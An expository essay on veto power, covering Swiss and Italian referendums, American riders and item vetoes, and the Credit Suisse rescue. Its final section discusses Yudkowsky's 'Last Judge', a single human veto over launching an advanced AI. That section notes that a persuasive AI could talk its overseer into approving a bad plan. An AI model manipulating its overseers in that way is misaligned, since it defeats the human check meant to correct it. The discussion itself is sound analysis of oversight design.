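Citizens used the initiative to regain their veto. Against the advice of the government and parliament, they narrowly approved an amendment in 1949 that limited how long an urgent law could last without their consent. Parliament can still put a law into force immediately if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees, but the law must have an end date. If the law has a basis in the constitution and is to last more than a year, voters can challenge it by referendum while it is in force. If they do, it expires after a year unless they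 have approved it. A law with no basis in the constitution expires after a year unless a majority of voters and a majority of cantons have approved it.

Parliament can avoid both kinds of vote by limiting an urgent law to one year or less. Voters also cannot challenge the government's emergency ordinances, such as those it used for the 2023 Credit Suisse guarantees.

Between 2007 and 2023, voters upheld the law in all four referendums on urgent laws already in force, but rejected 18 of the 48 other laws that opponents challenged. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, as saying that voters are more willing to oppose a law they have not yet seen in operation. Four cases are too few to prove this. Most also concerned Covid-19, and many people may have wanted to support the government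 during the pandemic.

The pandemic made urgent laws much more common. The Swiss Parliament counted 22 in the 2019–2023 term, more than in any other term since its records began in 1995. Opponents forced three votes on the Covid-19 law and its revisions and lost them all.

### Who can collect the signatures

In theory, any 50,000 citizens can use the veto, but collecting their signatures within 100 days takes people and often money. Bühlmann (2024), in *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr (seit 2012)*, lists many attempts that failed. In 2012 opponents of tax treaties with Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom fell about 1,400 to 3,200 signatures short. In 2013 opponents of higher charges to support renewable energy gave up because they lacked funding. In 2016 four committees run by private individuals tried to challenge the same immigration law, and none collected enough signatures.

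Parties, unions and large associations already have members and staff, so they can more easily make a believable threat to call a referendum. Linder and Mueller argue that this favors groups defending specific, short-term benefits over those with broad and long-term aims. A company that would lose money under a rule can organize against it more easily than millions of consumers can organize for a rule that would save each of them a little.

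Small groups sometimes win, as in 1969, when students at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology challenged a new law on their university and defeated it. The rules for collecting signatures also matter. During the pandemic, the government let committees hand in signatures that local authorities had not yet certified, which gave them the full 100 days to collect. In 2021 all eight attempts reached the threshold.

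Parliament also has some control over what voters can challenge. In 2013 the Social Democrats wanted to open a free trade agreement with China to an optional referendum, but the National Council refused. Parliament can combine measures, as it did with taxes and pensions in a package that voters accepted in 2019.

### Whether the veto favors the status quo

Critics of Swiss direct democracy often cite women's suffrage, which was decided by mandatory referendums, not optional ones. Giving women the vote meant changing the constitution, which automatically requires the consent of a majority of voters and cantons, without anyone having to collect signatures. Male voters rejected the change by about two to one in 1959, and women could not vote in federal elections until men approved a second proposal in 1971. The delay is strong evidence of what can happen when a group can refuse to share its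 power and those it excludes have no vote.

Maternity insurance is a better example of delay by optional referendum. A constitutional article of 1945 required the federal government to introduce it, but voters rejected laws to do so in 1987 and 1999. They accepted paid maternity leave only in 2004, almost 60 years after the article. Parliament caused much of the delay itself, but it would have introduced paid leave earlier if voters had not been able to reject its laws.

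In votes on social policy and public finance, the optional referendum has mostly slowed or blocked change, but voters have accepted some social reforms. They upheld a law against discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation in 2020 and same-sex marriage in 2021, both by clear majorities. They also sometimes use the veto against changes in the other direction, as in 2024, when they rejected two that would have strengthened landlords' position.

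Whether this serves voters depends on how much parliament disagrees with them. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) compared Swiss cantons, which all have referendums and initiatives but differ in how easy these are to use. They found that easier access brings policy closer to voters' wishes mainly where politicians and voters disagree.

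## The Italian abrogative referendum

On 12 May 1974 Italians voted on whether to repeal the December 1970 law that introduced divorce. Catholic groups had collected the signatures for the referendum, and the Christian Democrats, then the largest party, campaigned for repeal together with the neo-fascists. The Communists, the Socialists and several smaller parties defended the law. Turnout was 87.7 percent, and 59.3 percent of the valid votes were for keeping the law.

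The 1974 divorce referendum was Italy's first abrogative referendum, a vote on whether to repeal a law already in force. People who wanted to keep divorce therefore had to vote no, and some of its defenders thought they had lost votes because this confused people. The state broadcaster did not show that year's Eurovision Song Contest because its censors feared that the Italian entry, "Sì" ("Yes"), could influence the result.

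Article 75 of the Italian constitution lets 500,000 voters or five regional councils demand a referendum on repealing all or part of a law. The repeal succeeds if a majority of eligible voters take part and a majority of the valid votes favor it. These referendums cannot cover tax or budget laws, amnesties, pardons or the ratification of treaties. The constitution took effect in 1948, but parliament did not pass the law setting out the procedure until 1970.

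The required signatures now amount to about 1 percent of the electorate. Small parties can collect that many, and the Radical Party, which won around 2.5 percent of the vote in most national elections, has proposed more referendums than any other party. Since 2021 people have been able to sign online. A petition that year to decriminalize cannabis gathered about 330,000 signatures in three days, although the Constitutional Court later rejected the proposed referendum.

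### What the Constitutional Court allows

The Court of Cassation checks that each request follows the ordinary law on referendums, and the Constitutional Court then decides whether the constitution allows the question.

The Constitutional Court has added limits that Article 75 does not mention. In 1978 it refused several requests, including one to repeal 97 articles of the penal code in a single vote. The Court reasoned that if a question joins unrelated rules, a voter who wants to repeal only some of them must either repeal them all or keep them all. It therefore requires each question to have one clear aim. *Sentenza 47/1991* (1991) repeats this reasoning.

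The Court also protects laws that the constitution requires. Voters can change the rules for electing a constitutional body, for example, but they cannot leave the body without electoral rules.

### Writing law by crossing out words

Because voters can repeal part of a law, promoters can choose which words to strike. Suppose a law reads "Shops may open on Sundays only in December." Repealing the whole sentence might leave the matter unclear, but striking the words "only in December" lets shops open every Sunday.

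In 1991 promoters used this method to change elections to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Voters chose a party's list and could then mark three or four preferred candidates on it, depending on the size of the district. The promoters thought this encouraged fraud and wanted to allow only one preference, so they proposed to strike the sentence that set the number. Under the remaining text, a voter could still express "the preference" for candidates on her list. Critics objected that without a number, people might read this as allowing any number. The Court answered that the singular noun meant one. In June 1991, 95.6 percent voted for the change.

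The government's lawyers objected more broadly that the promoters were proposing a new rule under the guise of repeal, a power the constitution's framers had deliberately withheld from voters. They also pointed out that in October 1947 the constituent assembly had approved an amendment exempting electoral laws from repeal by referendum, but the final text omitted it. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the constitution to correct an omission. It accepted that a deletion could produce a different rule, as long as that rule followed directly from the words that remained.

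The most important deletion was in the Senate's electoral law, which provided for 315 seats and divided the country into 238 districts. A candidate needed at least 65 percent of the vote to win a district outright. Candidates had done so in only one or two cases, so parties received nearly all seats in proportion to their votes. The Court's *Sentenza 32/1993* (1993) lists the words that a committee including the politician Mariotto Segni wanted to strike and explains how the law would work without them.

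| The law before | What the promoters struck | The law after |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate with the most votes wins the district if this is at least 65 percent of the total | The 65 percent condition | The candidate with the most votes wins the district |
| In a district with an outright winner, no candidate's votes count toward the proportional seats | The words that applied this to everyone who stood there | Only the winner's votes do not count |
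| If only one district in a region has no outright winner, its leading candidate wins | The word "only" and the reference to the leading candidate | If the leading candidates tie, the older one wins |

The first change made the second necessary. Suppose the candidates in a district receive 40,000, 35,000 and 25,000 votes. Under the old wording, an outright win removed all 100,000 votes from the proportional count. Once every district had an outright winner, no votes would have been left for distributing the other 77 seats. After the deletion, the losers' 60,000 votes still counted toward those seats. Deletions alone had produced a Senate with 238 members elected by district and 77 by proportional representation.

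In 1991 the Court had refused an earlier version of this question that struck different words. The remaining text could have meant either that the leading candidate won in every district or that only the candidate with the best result in the whole region did. The Court feared that this ambiguity could prevent the country from electing a Senate. The new version had to leave a coherent law that would work immediately, even if parliament did nothing. The Court admitted that the law would still have flaws, such as a balance between the two methods that varied by region, but parliament could correct those.

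On 18 April 1993, 82.7 percent voted to delete a few phrases from the Senate's electoral law, with a turnout of 77 percent. In response, parliament adopted a similar system for both chambers that August, with about three-quarters of the seats going to district winners.

The promoters had directive power because they chose which words to strike. But they depended on the text parliament had written, and a law without the 65 percent condition would have given them much less scope to change the system. Voters could only accept or reject the proposed deletions. They probably relied on campaigners to explain the effect, since few people could have worked out a new electoral system from a list of deleted phrases.

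The Court has continued to limit the method. In 1999 it admitted a referendum question that would have given the Chamber's proportional seats to the best losing candidates in the districts. *Da un sistema elettorale misto a uno maggioritario puro via referendum abrogativo* quotes the Court's reasoning that the deletion did not create an entirely different system, because it relied on a mechanism already in the law.

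A request to repeal a 2015 labor reform failed this test in the Court's *Sentenza n. 26* (2017). Italy's largest union federation wanted to restore unfairly dismissed workers' right to get their jobs back. An older law gave this right in firms with more than 15 employees and on farms with more than five. The union proposed to strike the number 15 and the reference to farms, which would have applied the threshold of five to every employer. The Court held that this would create a new rule. The case is hard to distinguish from the 1999 one, since both deletions extended a rule from a few cases to many.

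### Winning by staying home

The people who voted to repeal the divorce law in 1974 made up about 35 percent of the electorate. If everyone who wanted to keep the law had stayed home, turnout would have been below 40 percent and the law would have survived with no votes in its favor.

A boycott can also save a law that would lose at the ballot. Suppose 35 percent of the electorate want to repeal a law, 25 percent want to keep it and 40 percent do not care. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 60 percent and the law is repealed. If its defenders stay home, turnout is 35 percent and the law stands. The boycott works whenever supporters of repeal make up less than half of the electorate and the people who do not care also stay home.

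The 1999 vote on the Chamber's proportional seats came closest to meeting the turnout requirement without reaching it. Larger parties supported repeal and smaller ones opposed it. About 21.2 million people voted yes and just under 2 million voted no, so 91.5 percent of the valid votes favored repeal. But only 49.58 percent of eligible voters took part (24,447,521 of 49,309,060), which was 207,010 too few for the vote to be valid. If that many more opponents had voted no, the repeal would have passed.

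The rule can also let a smaller group succeed where a larger one fails. In 1999, 42.9 percent of the electorate voted for repeal, but the referendum failed. In 1995, at most 31.5 percent voted to end the requirement that the state broadcaster be publicly owned, and the repeal passed because enough opponents turned out to make the vote valid.

| Year | Questions | Turnout | Law repealed | Repeal rejected | Too few voters |
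|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1985 | 9 | 78–88% | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1987 | 5 | 65% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990 | 3 | 43% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1991 | 1 | 62.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1993 | 8 | 77% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1995 | 12 | 57–58% | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 1997 | 7 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1999 | 1 | 49.6% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2000 | 7 | 32% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2003 | 2 | 26% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2005 | 4 | 26% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2009 | 3 | 23–24% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
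| 2011 | 4 | 55% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 1 | 31% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| June 2025 | 5 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The 2011 figure includes Italians living abroad, who rarely vote. Turnout within Italy was about 57 percent.

Since 1997 only four of 39 questions have succeeded. The other 35 failed because too few people voted, although in 34 of them most voters wanted repeal. Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026) describes abstention as a deliberate political strategy. In 1991 the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi suggested that people go to the beach instead of voting, but enough people voted to make the referendum on preferences valid. In 2005 Catholic leaders urged people not to vote on four questions about embryo research and fertility treatment, and turnout was 26 percent.

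We cannot tell from the results alone how many people stayed home on purpose. If opponents and supporters of repeal were equally likely to abstain, we would expect more no votes than there were in 2005, when between 78 and 89 percent voted yes. But promoters tend to choose popular causes, and people who want a change may be keener to vote than people content with the law.

Declining voter turnout has made boycotts easier. More than 90 percent of Italians voted in the general elections of the 1970s, so opponents of repeal would have had to keep over 40 percent of the electorate at home. About 64 percent voted in the 2022 general election. If the other 36 percent also stay home for referendums, opponents need only another 14 percent of the electorate to abstain. A boycott also weakens the secret ballot. In a village where the law's defenders are staying home, anyone who goes to vote effectively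 reveals that she wants to repeal it.

There is still a reason to require some minimum level of support. In 2022, 54 percent of voters supported repealing a law that keeps people convicted of certain crimes out of public office. Turnout was 20 percent, so they made up about 11 percent of the electorate. A rule requiring yes votes from, say, a quarter of the electorate would have stopped this repeal without ever letting a no vote help the yes side. The 1999 repeal would easily have met that requirement.

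A constitutional reform that voters rejected in December 2016 would have lowered the quorum to half the turnout at the last general election if promoters collected 800,000 signatures. The lower quorum would have been about 32 percent for the June 2025 referendums, which would still have failed. As of November 2026, according to Articolotre, the quorum was still a majority of eligible voters.

The Constitutional Court's choice of questions can also affect turnout, because several questions usually share a voting day. In January 2025 the Court admitted four questions on labor law and one on citizenship, but rejected one on a law giving more powers to some regions. The rejected question was the most prominent of the six and probably the most likely to draw voters, so its absence made the others less likely to reach the quorum.

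### Constitutional referendums have no quorum

Italy uses a different procedure for constitutional amendments. If parliament passes an amendment without a two-thirds majority in both chambers, 500,000 voters, five regional councils or a fifth of the members of either chamber can demand a referendum before it takes effect. A yes vote approves the amendment, and there is no minimum turnout, so opponents have to vote no to block it.

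This may explain a contrast between two votes on the judiciary. In 2022, 74 percent of voters in an abrogative referendum chose to separate the careers of judges and prosecutors, but turnout was only 20 percent. In 2026 a constitutional reform with the same aim went to a referendum with no quorum requirement, and 53 percent voted no on a turnout of 56 percent. The 2026 reform also included other changes, such as a new disciplinary court, and people may have changed their minds in four years. But the 74 percent in 2022 was a poor guide to what the whole electorate wanted.

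### What parliament did after losing

In April 1993 voters repealed eight laws in one day. One of them gave state money to political parties, and 90.3 percent voted to repeal it during a series of corruption scandals. In December parliament passed a law that reimbursed parties for election expenses, and in 1999 it set new payments that did not depend on what the parties had actually spent. Opponents forced a vote on these reimbursements in 2000. 71 percent voted for repeal, but only 32 percent of the electorate took part. Parliament did not phase out direct state funding until the following decade.

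In 1993, 70 percent also voted to abolish the Ministry of Agriculture. Before the end of the year, parliament created a Ministry of Agricultural, Food and Forestry Resources. Italy still needed a representative in European farm policy negotiations, and the new ministry left more to the regions. In 1997, 67 percent voted to abolish the new ministry, but the referendum failed because turnout was 30 percent, below the quorum. The quorum therefore protected parliament's replacements, because too few of the voters who had been angry enough to turn out the first time did so again.

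The Court's *Sentenza 68/1978* (1978) confirms that parliament can also change a law while a referendum on it is pending. But if the new law keeps the principles and essential content of the old one, the vote goes ahead on the new text. In 2011 the government rewrote its plans for nuclear power a few weeks before a referendum. The Court of Cassation moved the question to the new provisions, and 94 percent voted to repeal them.

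The same day, voters repealed a rule that limited when towns could hand local services, such as water or waste collection, to companies they owned. Under that rule, towns usually had to hold a competition open to private firms. The repeal became official in July, and 23 days after its publication the government issued a decree with new rules, entitled an adaptation to the referendum and to European law. The decree repeated much of the repealed rule and its regulations, often word for word, and made it even harder for towns to use their own companies.

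Six regions challenged the decree. The Court's *Sentenza 199/2012* (2012) records the government's defense that the new rules encouraged a different kind of competition and that the referendum had left a gap in the law. The government had also exempted water, the service that had dominated the campaign. The Court answered that voters had repealed the earlier rules for nearly all local services. In July 2012 it struck down the new rules, which had been in force for eleven months. According to Marotta (2012), the choice of how to run these services then returned to local authorities.

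The Court had said in earlier judgments that parliament may not restore what voters have repealed. According to Ferri's *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore*, this was the first time it had struck down a law on that ground.

Referendum organizers cannot themselves enforce the ban on reenacting a law that voters have repealed. In 1997 the Constitutional Court refused to hear organizers who complained that parliament had reproduced a law repealed a few months before, because their constitutional role had ended with the vote. The regions could sue over the decree in 2011 because it also affected their own powers. Otherwise, someone has to challenge the new law in an ordinary lawsuit and persuade a judge to refer it to the Court.

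The ban also has no fixed length. The Court said that it applies until the political situation or the facts change enough to justify restoring the old rules. It did not say whether a general election is enough of a change. If it is, a new parliament could restore a repealed law within five years, or sooner after an early election. A permanent ban would have its own drawback, because a majority in 2026 could not restore a law that voters repealed in 1987.

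The electoral system that grew out of the 1993 vote was used for three general elections. In 2005, parliament abolished its districts and brought back proportional representation, with extra seats for the winning party or coalition. In 2009, promoters again tried to change the system by striking words from the law. The Piedmont regional council's *I referendum elettorali* explains that the deletion would have given the extra seats to the largest single party instead of a coalition. More than three-quarters of those who voted were in favor, but fewer than one in four eligible voters took part.

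## Riders, packages and the Credit Suisse rescue: how proposers get round a veto

Italy's parliament sometimes responded to a successful veto by passing much the same law again. Proposers can also keep a veto holder from refusing, or make her refusal useless, by joining a measure she dislikes to one she needs, committing themselves before she votes, or dividing a large change into steps too small to be worth blocking.

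### Riders on bills a president needs

Suppose a president values measure A at 8 and measure B at −7. If Congress sends them separately, she signs A, vetoes B and gains 8. If Congress puts both in one bill, she gains 1 by signing and nothing by refusing, so she signs. Americans call a measure attached to a bill on another subject a rider.

She could refuse and hope that Congress sends back A alone. If refusing does her no harm, this is worth trying when the chance of getting A alone is better than one in eight. But if her refusal shuts government offices for a few weeks, a loss to her of 5, the chance has to be better than three in four. Riders therefore work best on spending bills. Since 1976 Congress has attached a ban on most federal funding of abortion, the Hyde Amendment, to its yearly spending bills. President Joe Biden left the ban out of the budgets he proposed, but Congress included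 it in the spending bills and he signed them.

Presidents do sometimes veto such packages. *The Item Veto's Sting* (Brown, 2012) describes how Gerald Ford vetoed a $3.3 billion military bill because one clause required advance notice to Congress of base closures. Congress wanted the rest of the bill too, so it soon passed a nearly identical one with that clause changed, and Ford signed it. In 1987 Ronald Reagan vetoed a highway bill containing 152 local projects he considered wasteful, but Congress overrode him. *Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) reports that Congress had overridden only 104 of 1,448 regular vetoes by 1992. Having projects in many districts probably helped to assemble the two-thirds majority against Reagan.

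A president can also sign a bill and then resist the rider. In 2005 Congress attached rules on the treatment of terrorism suspects to a military spending bill. George W. Bush signed it but said he would interpret the rules in line with his constitutional authority as commander in chief. Bush issued hundreds of such objections, and Richard Nixon's former counsel John Dean compared them to item vetoes.

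### What an item veto changes

An item veto lets an executive strike parts of a bill and sign the rest. *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) compares this power with a veto over whole bills. In the paper's model, one party (Left) controls the legislature and the other (Right) controls the executive.

The following payoffs fit their model. A universal project, such as repairing a dam, gives each party 12. Each party also has a good project, which gives it 7 and the other party −3, and a bad project, which gives it 4 and the other party −6. If nothing passes, both get 0.

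| Right's power | What passes | Left gets | Right gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Universal project and both of Left's own projects | 23 | 3 |
| Veto over the whole bill | The same | 23 | 3 |
| Item veto | Universal project only | 12 | 12 |
| Alternating item veto | Universal project and each party's good project | 16 | 16 |

The veto over whole bills gains Right nothing here, because Right needs the dam too much to refuse the bill. An item veto protects Right much better, but it also prevents a trade in which each party accepts the other's good project and both gain 4. Left will not include Right's project, because Right would keep it and strike Left's.

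Fox and Polborn propose an alternating item veto to save such trades. After the executive strikes an item, the legislature may strike another, and they take turns until one side stops. If Right strikes Left's good project, Left can strike Right's, so neither strikes the other's.

Governors in 44 states have an item veto, yet Fox and Polborn report that a large body of research finds little effect on state spending. One possible explanation they offer is that parties that expect to take turns in power may agree to tolerate each other's projects. Such an agreement holds best when both parties would lose a lot if it broke down. An item veto can make that loss larger, so it could even lead to higher spending.

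Total spending is also an incomplete measure, because a governor can use an item veto to get a different mix of projects at the same cost. Brown argues that earlier theories underestimated the item veto because they gave too little weight to bundling. When a bill covers many issues, the legislature can offset a change the governor dislikes with one she wants, and an item veto takes this advantage away. Brown's computer simulations suggest that this often matters, but they don't show how actual governors have fared.

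Congress gave the president a kind of item veto in 1996. Bill Clinton used it to cancel 82 items before the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The majority held that the Constitution lets a president return a whole bill to Congress but not change a law after signing it.

Striking words can give an executive directive power, as it did for Italy's referendum promoters. In 2023 Wisconsin's legislature passed a bill letting school districts raise more money per student each year through the 2024–25 school year. Governor Tony Evers, who has an unusually broad item veto, struck the "20" and the hyphen, which changed the end date to 2425. The state's supreme court upheld this 400-year extension in 2025.

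Most state constitutions contain a single-subject rule, which restrains the legislature instead of adding to the governor's power. The rule forbids the legislature to combine unrelated measures in one bill, but someone has to decide which measures are unrelated. Brown points out that a cigarette tax and a new freeway can be two issues, health and transport, or two parts of one dispute about the size of government.

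### The Swiss tax and pension package of 2019

In February 2017, 59 percent of Swiss voters rejected a corporate tax reform. That September they narrowly rejected a pension reform. The government still needed a new tax law, because other countries were pressing Switzerland to end its special low rates for some international companies. In 2018 parliament passed a law that combined a revised tax reform with about 2 billion francs a year in extra pension funding. Opponents called this a *Kuhhandel*, or cattle deal, and forced a referendum. In May 2019, 66 percent voted for the package.

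A package can win even if each part would lose alone. Imagine three equal groups of voters. Business owners gain 5 from the tax reform and lose 3 from the pension funding. Pensioners lose 3 from the tax reform and gain 5 from the funding. Young employees lose 1 from each. Two of the three groups would reject each measure if it came up separately. Together, the measures leave the owners and the pensioners 2 better off each, so the package passes. Their combined gain of 4 exceeds the young employees' loss of 2.

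But if the young employees lost 4 from each measure, the package would pass by the same margin, even though their loss of 8 would be twice what the others gained. We therefore cannot tell from the 2019 vote whether the package was a good compromise or a way to pass two unpopular laws by imposing the losses on a minority. A strict single-subject rule would have prevented the package in either case. Such a rule could also prevent useful bundles, like the single list of American base closures, if it were applied strictly enough.

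### The Credit Suisse guarantees

Suppose a decision would leave a veto holder 6 points worse off. If the proposer asks first, she vetoes it. If the proposer acts first and reversing the decision would leave her 10 points worse off, she lets it stand. By acting first, the proposer has worsened her reversion, which is the outcome she gets if she vetoes.

On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over its failing rival Credit Suisse. To make this possible, the government guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank to Credit Suisse. It also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on some of the assets it was taking over. Together, the two guarantees exceeded a year's federal spending.

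Parliament normally has to approve such commitments first. In an emergency, the government needs only the consent of the Finance Delegation, six members of parliament, three from each chamber. The Finance Delegation (2023) said that day that it had approved both guarantees after finding them lawful, necessary, unforeseeable and urgent. The government still had to submit them to the full parliament afterwards.

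Parliament met in special session on 11 April. The Council of States approved the guarantees with 29 of its 46 members in favor, according to BusinessWorld's *Credit Suisse rescue receives initial snub from Swiss parliament*. The National Council rejected them by 102 votes to 71, with left and right joining in what the Associated Press (2023) called an unusual alliance. The next morning the Council of States amended the measure to seek a compromise, but the National Council rejected it again, by 103 to 71, NDTV reported.

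The guarantees stayed in force. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council discusses outcome of extraordinary session* (2023) explains that the state had already bound itself to the National Bank and UBS, and had needed only the Finance Delegation's consent to do so. The government argued that it could not act effectively in a crisis if parliament could cancel such promises. This is hard to dispute, since UBS would have had little reason to rely on a guarantee that parliament might cancel three weeks later. But it meant that only the Delegation's six members could block the guarantees, and they had to decide within a day.

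The staff of parliament's finance committees had advised in March that a refusal would not affect the commitments. Members could therefore protest without risking a banking crisis, so the 103 votes do not show how many would have stopped the rescue if they could. The government promised to consider parliament's views when negotiating the details with UBS, as long as this did not endanger the takeover.

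UBS gave up the guarantees that August, and the state never had to pay out on them. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis (Schweizer Parlament, *Die Lehren aus der CS-Krise*, 2024). That finding supports the rescue, but another government could use the same procedure for a worse decision.

The procedure has changed little since. According to Frick, a National Council committee asked for a study of how parliament could play a larger part in the use of emergency law, and the justice minister said the government was somewhat reluctant because parliament had just adopted new rules on the subject. The government has concentrated on making another rescue less likely. FX News Group's *Swiss Federal Council draws lessons from Credit Suisse crisis* (2025) lists plans for stricter capital requirements and more powers for the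 financial regulator, FINMA. The Finanzdelegation (2026) reports approving two urgent requests in 2025.

In October 2025 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a shareholder's claim for 140,783 francs in damages over the rescue (Bundesgericht, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). In its written reasons, the court accepted that the conditions for using emergency law had been met, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). In October 2026 it upheld the government's cuts to former Credit Suisse managers' bonuses, reversing a lower court (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026).

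Bondholders have done better so far. As part of the rescue, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) reports that the order had no legal basis and that an emergency provision behind it, issued the same day, was unconstitutional. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal, which was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bondholders might eventually recover money, but the two banks have already merged.

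### Ten steps of four

Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* 73, which McCarty and Poole quote, that an executive without a veto might be "gradually stripped of his authorities by successive resolutions." This can also happen to an executive with a veto, because using it takes time and goodwill and may start a public fight. Suppose each veto does her 5 units of harm, and the legislature takes ten steps that each do her 4. She accepts every step and suffers 40 units of harm, although she would have vetoed a single bill that did that much.

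Seeing the whole plan in advance may not protect her. If the legislature is certain to try again after each refusal, she loses 50 by blocking all ten steps and 40 by accepting them. But if there is even a 3 percent chance that refusing the first step will end the series, she should refuse it. She loses 5 by refusing, but she avoids a harm of 4 and has a small chance of avoiding the other 36. That chance is worth less at each later step, because there is less harm left to avoid.

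Hungary's Communists used small steps against the Smallholders, a center-right party that won 57 percent of the vote in November 1945. The Communists won 17 percent, but they had the support of the occupying Soviet army and soon controlled the police. In March 1946 they and their allies organized mass demonstrations and demanded that the Smallholders expel some deputies as reactionaries. The Smallholders had enough seats to refuse, but they feared a break with the Communists and expelled about 20.

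Police then accused other Smallholders of a conspiracy. When parliament refused to lift the immunity of the party's general secretary, Béla Kovács, Soviet forces arrested him in February 1947. Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy resigned under threat that May, and in August his party won only 15 percent of the vote. By 1949 the ballot had only one list of candidates. The Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi later described slicing away his opponents like salami.

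Each expulsion also removed people who might have resisted the next demand, so refusing became harder each time. The Smallholders' best chance to resist was probably in early 1946, but the arrest of Kovács suggests that the Soviet Union might have overridden a refusal then too.

Cumulative review can help when the proposer obeys the law. The veto holder judges each step together with those before it, so in the example she would see a total harm of 8 at the second step. The European Court of Justice required something similar in 1999. Ireland required environmental assessments for peat extraction only on sites of at least 50 hectares. No peat project had ever been assessed, although many smaller projects were steadily destroying bogs. The court held that Ireland had to prevent developers from avoiding assessment by splitting up projects.

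Cumulative review does not undo the steps already taken. To undo them, the veto holder needs a right to reopen earlier decisions, as Italian voters can with many laws. If she could cancel all earlier steps for a single payment of 5, the legislature would gain nothing by taking any step after the first. But people cannot safely rely on a decision that someone may reopen, which is why the Swiss government would not let parliament cancel its guarantees.

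An expiry date, like those in Swiss urgent laws, makes the proposer seek consent again. The measure ends unless the veto holder agrees to renew it, so she no longer has to push for its repeal. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which gave investigators wide access to business records, had an expiry date. Congress renewed the power repeatedly until March 2020, when it lapsed because the two houses and the president could not agree on another extension.

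Proposers can also get round an expiry date by bundling. In December 2023, a law that let American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants was about to expire. Congress put a four-month extension into the annual defense bill, so members could vote against the extension only by voting against the whole bill.

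## The Last Judge: one final human yes or no over an advanced AI

A proposer can wear down a veto holder by asking repeatedly, but this is harder if she decides everything in one vote. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered a veto of this kind. Just before an extremely capable AI began to act on the world, one person, whom he called the Last Judge, would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

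Yudkowsky was asking what goal to give such an AI. He did not trust anyone to write the right moral rules, and he guessed that if he drew up ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. He proposed that the AI work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were." For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in one sense Fred wants box B. The AI would apply this reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions, including moral ones, and would act where the answers largely agreed. Yudkowsky called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

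Because the programmers might define this goal badly, Yudkowsky suggested that they could appoint a tolerant, broad-minded judge to check the outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. After a 1, the programmers would start the AI and have no further special say. He was not sure that a judge would be necessary and expected the arrangement to be hard to set up safely.

### Why the judge may not edit

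Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." To explain why, he imagined al-Qaeda members who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. They would be tempted to check that humanity ended up Muslim and to change the program if it did not. He would want them to resist that temptation, so he thought he should resist it too. A judge who could edit the outcome could impose his own religion or politics on everyone, so the judge can only choose between the AI's plan and no AI.

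A judge who can refuse repeatedly can steer the outcome as well as block it. Suppose the programmers write a new version after each refusal, and one version in 100 would put the judge's religion in charge. If he holds out for that version, he has a 3 percent chance of seeing it within three tries, 15 percent within sixteen and 63 percent within a hundred. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Yudkowsky thought programmers who needed more than three were incompetent.

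The limit also fails if the judge can bargain. He could tell the programmers in advance what he would refuse, and they might write the next version to please him.

### Whether the past should have a veto over the future

Yudkowsky doubted that people today should be able to reject a future that wiser people would choose. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might then question abolition itself. He thought even a very good future was certain to contain something that would horrify us.

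His example also shows that the verdict depends heavily on who judges. An enslaved American in 1800 would probably have approved of the year 2000, even if it shocked them. A single judge, however tolerant, would be deciding for billions of people with different reasons to want change.

A judge is more useful against outcomes that people of any period would reject. A judge from 1800 could have refused one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI learns to make humans smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He would have had more trouble with another, in which future people let infants develop into strange minds of their own instead of human adults. In that case the judge sees the grieving parents and reads the philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky wrote that if he set ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers.

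It is hard to say how much the AI should explain to the judge, because she may refuse a good future if she does not understand it, but an AI that argues well may persuade her to approve a bad one. Yudkowsky leaned toward silence, at least once the AI was running. He thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies.

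Yudkowsky also wrote that if the programmers said no before the final launch, humanity would be no worse off than before. That depends on what rival projects are doing. Suppose the judge sees a flawed AI that she values at −20. If refusing it leaves the world as it is, at 0, she should refuse. But if there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will then launch an AI worth −100, refusing is worth −50, and she should approve the flawed one. Yudkowsky had reason to worry about this, because he expected careless projects to kill everyone if they succeeded.

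### Why a judge does not replace a good goal

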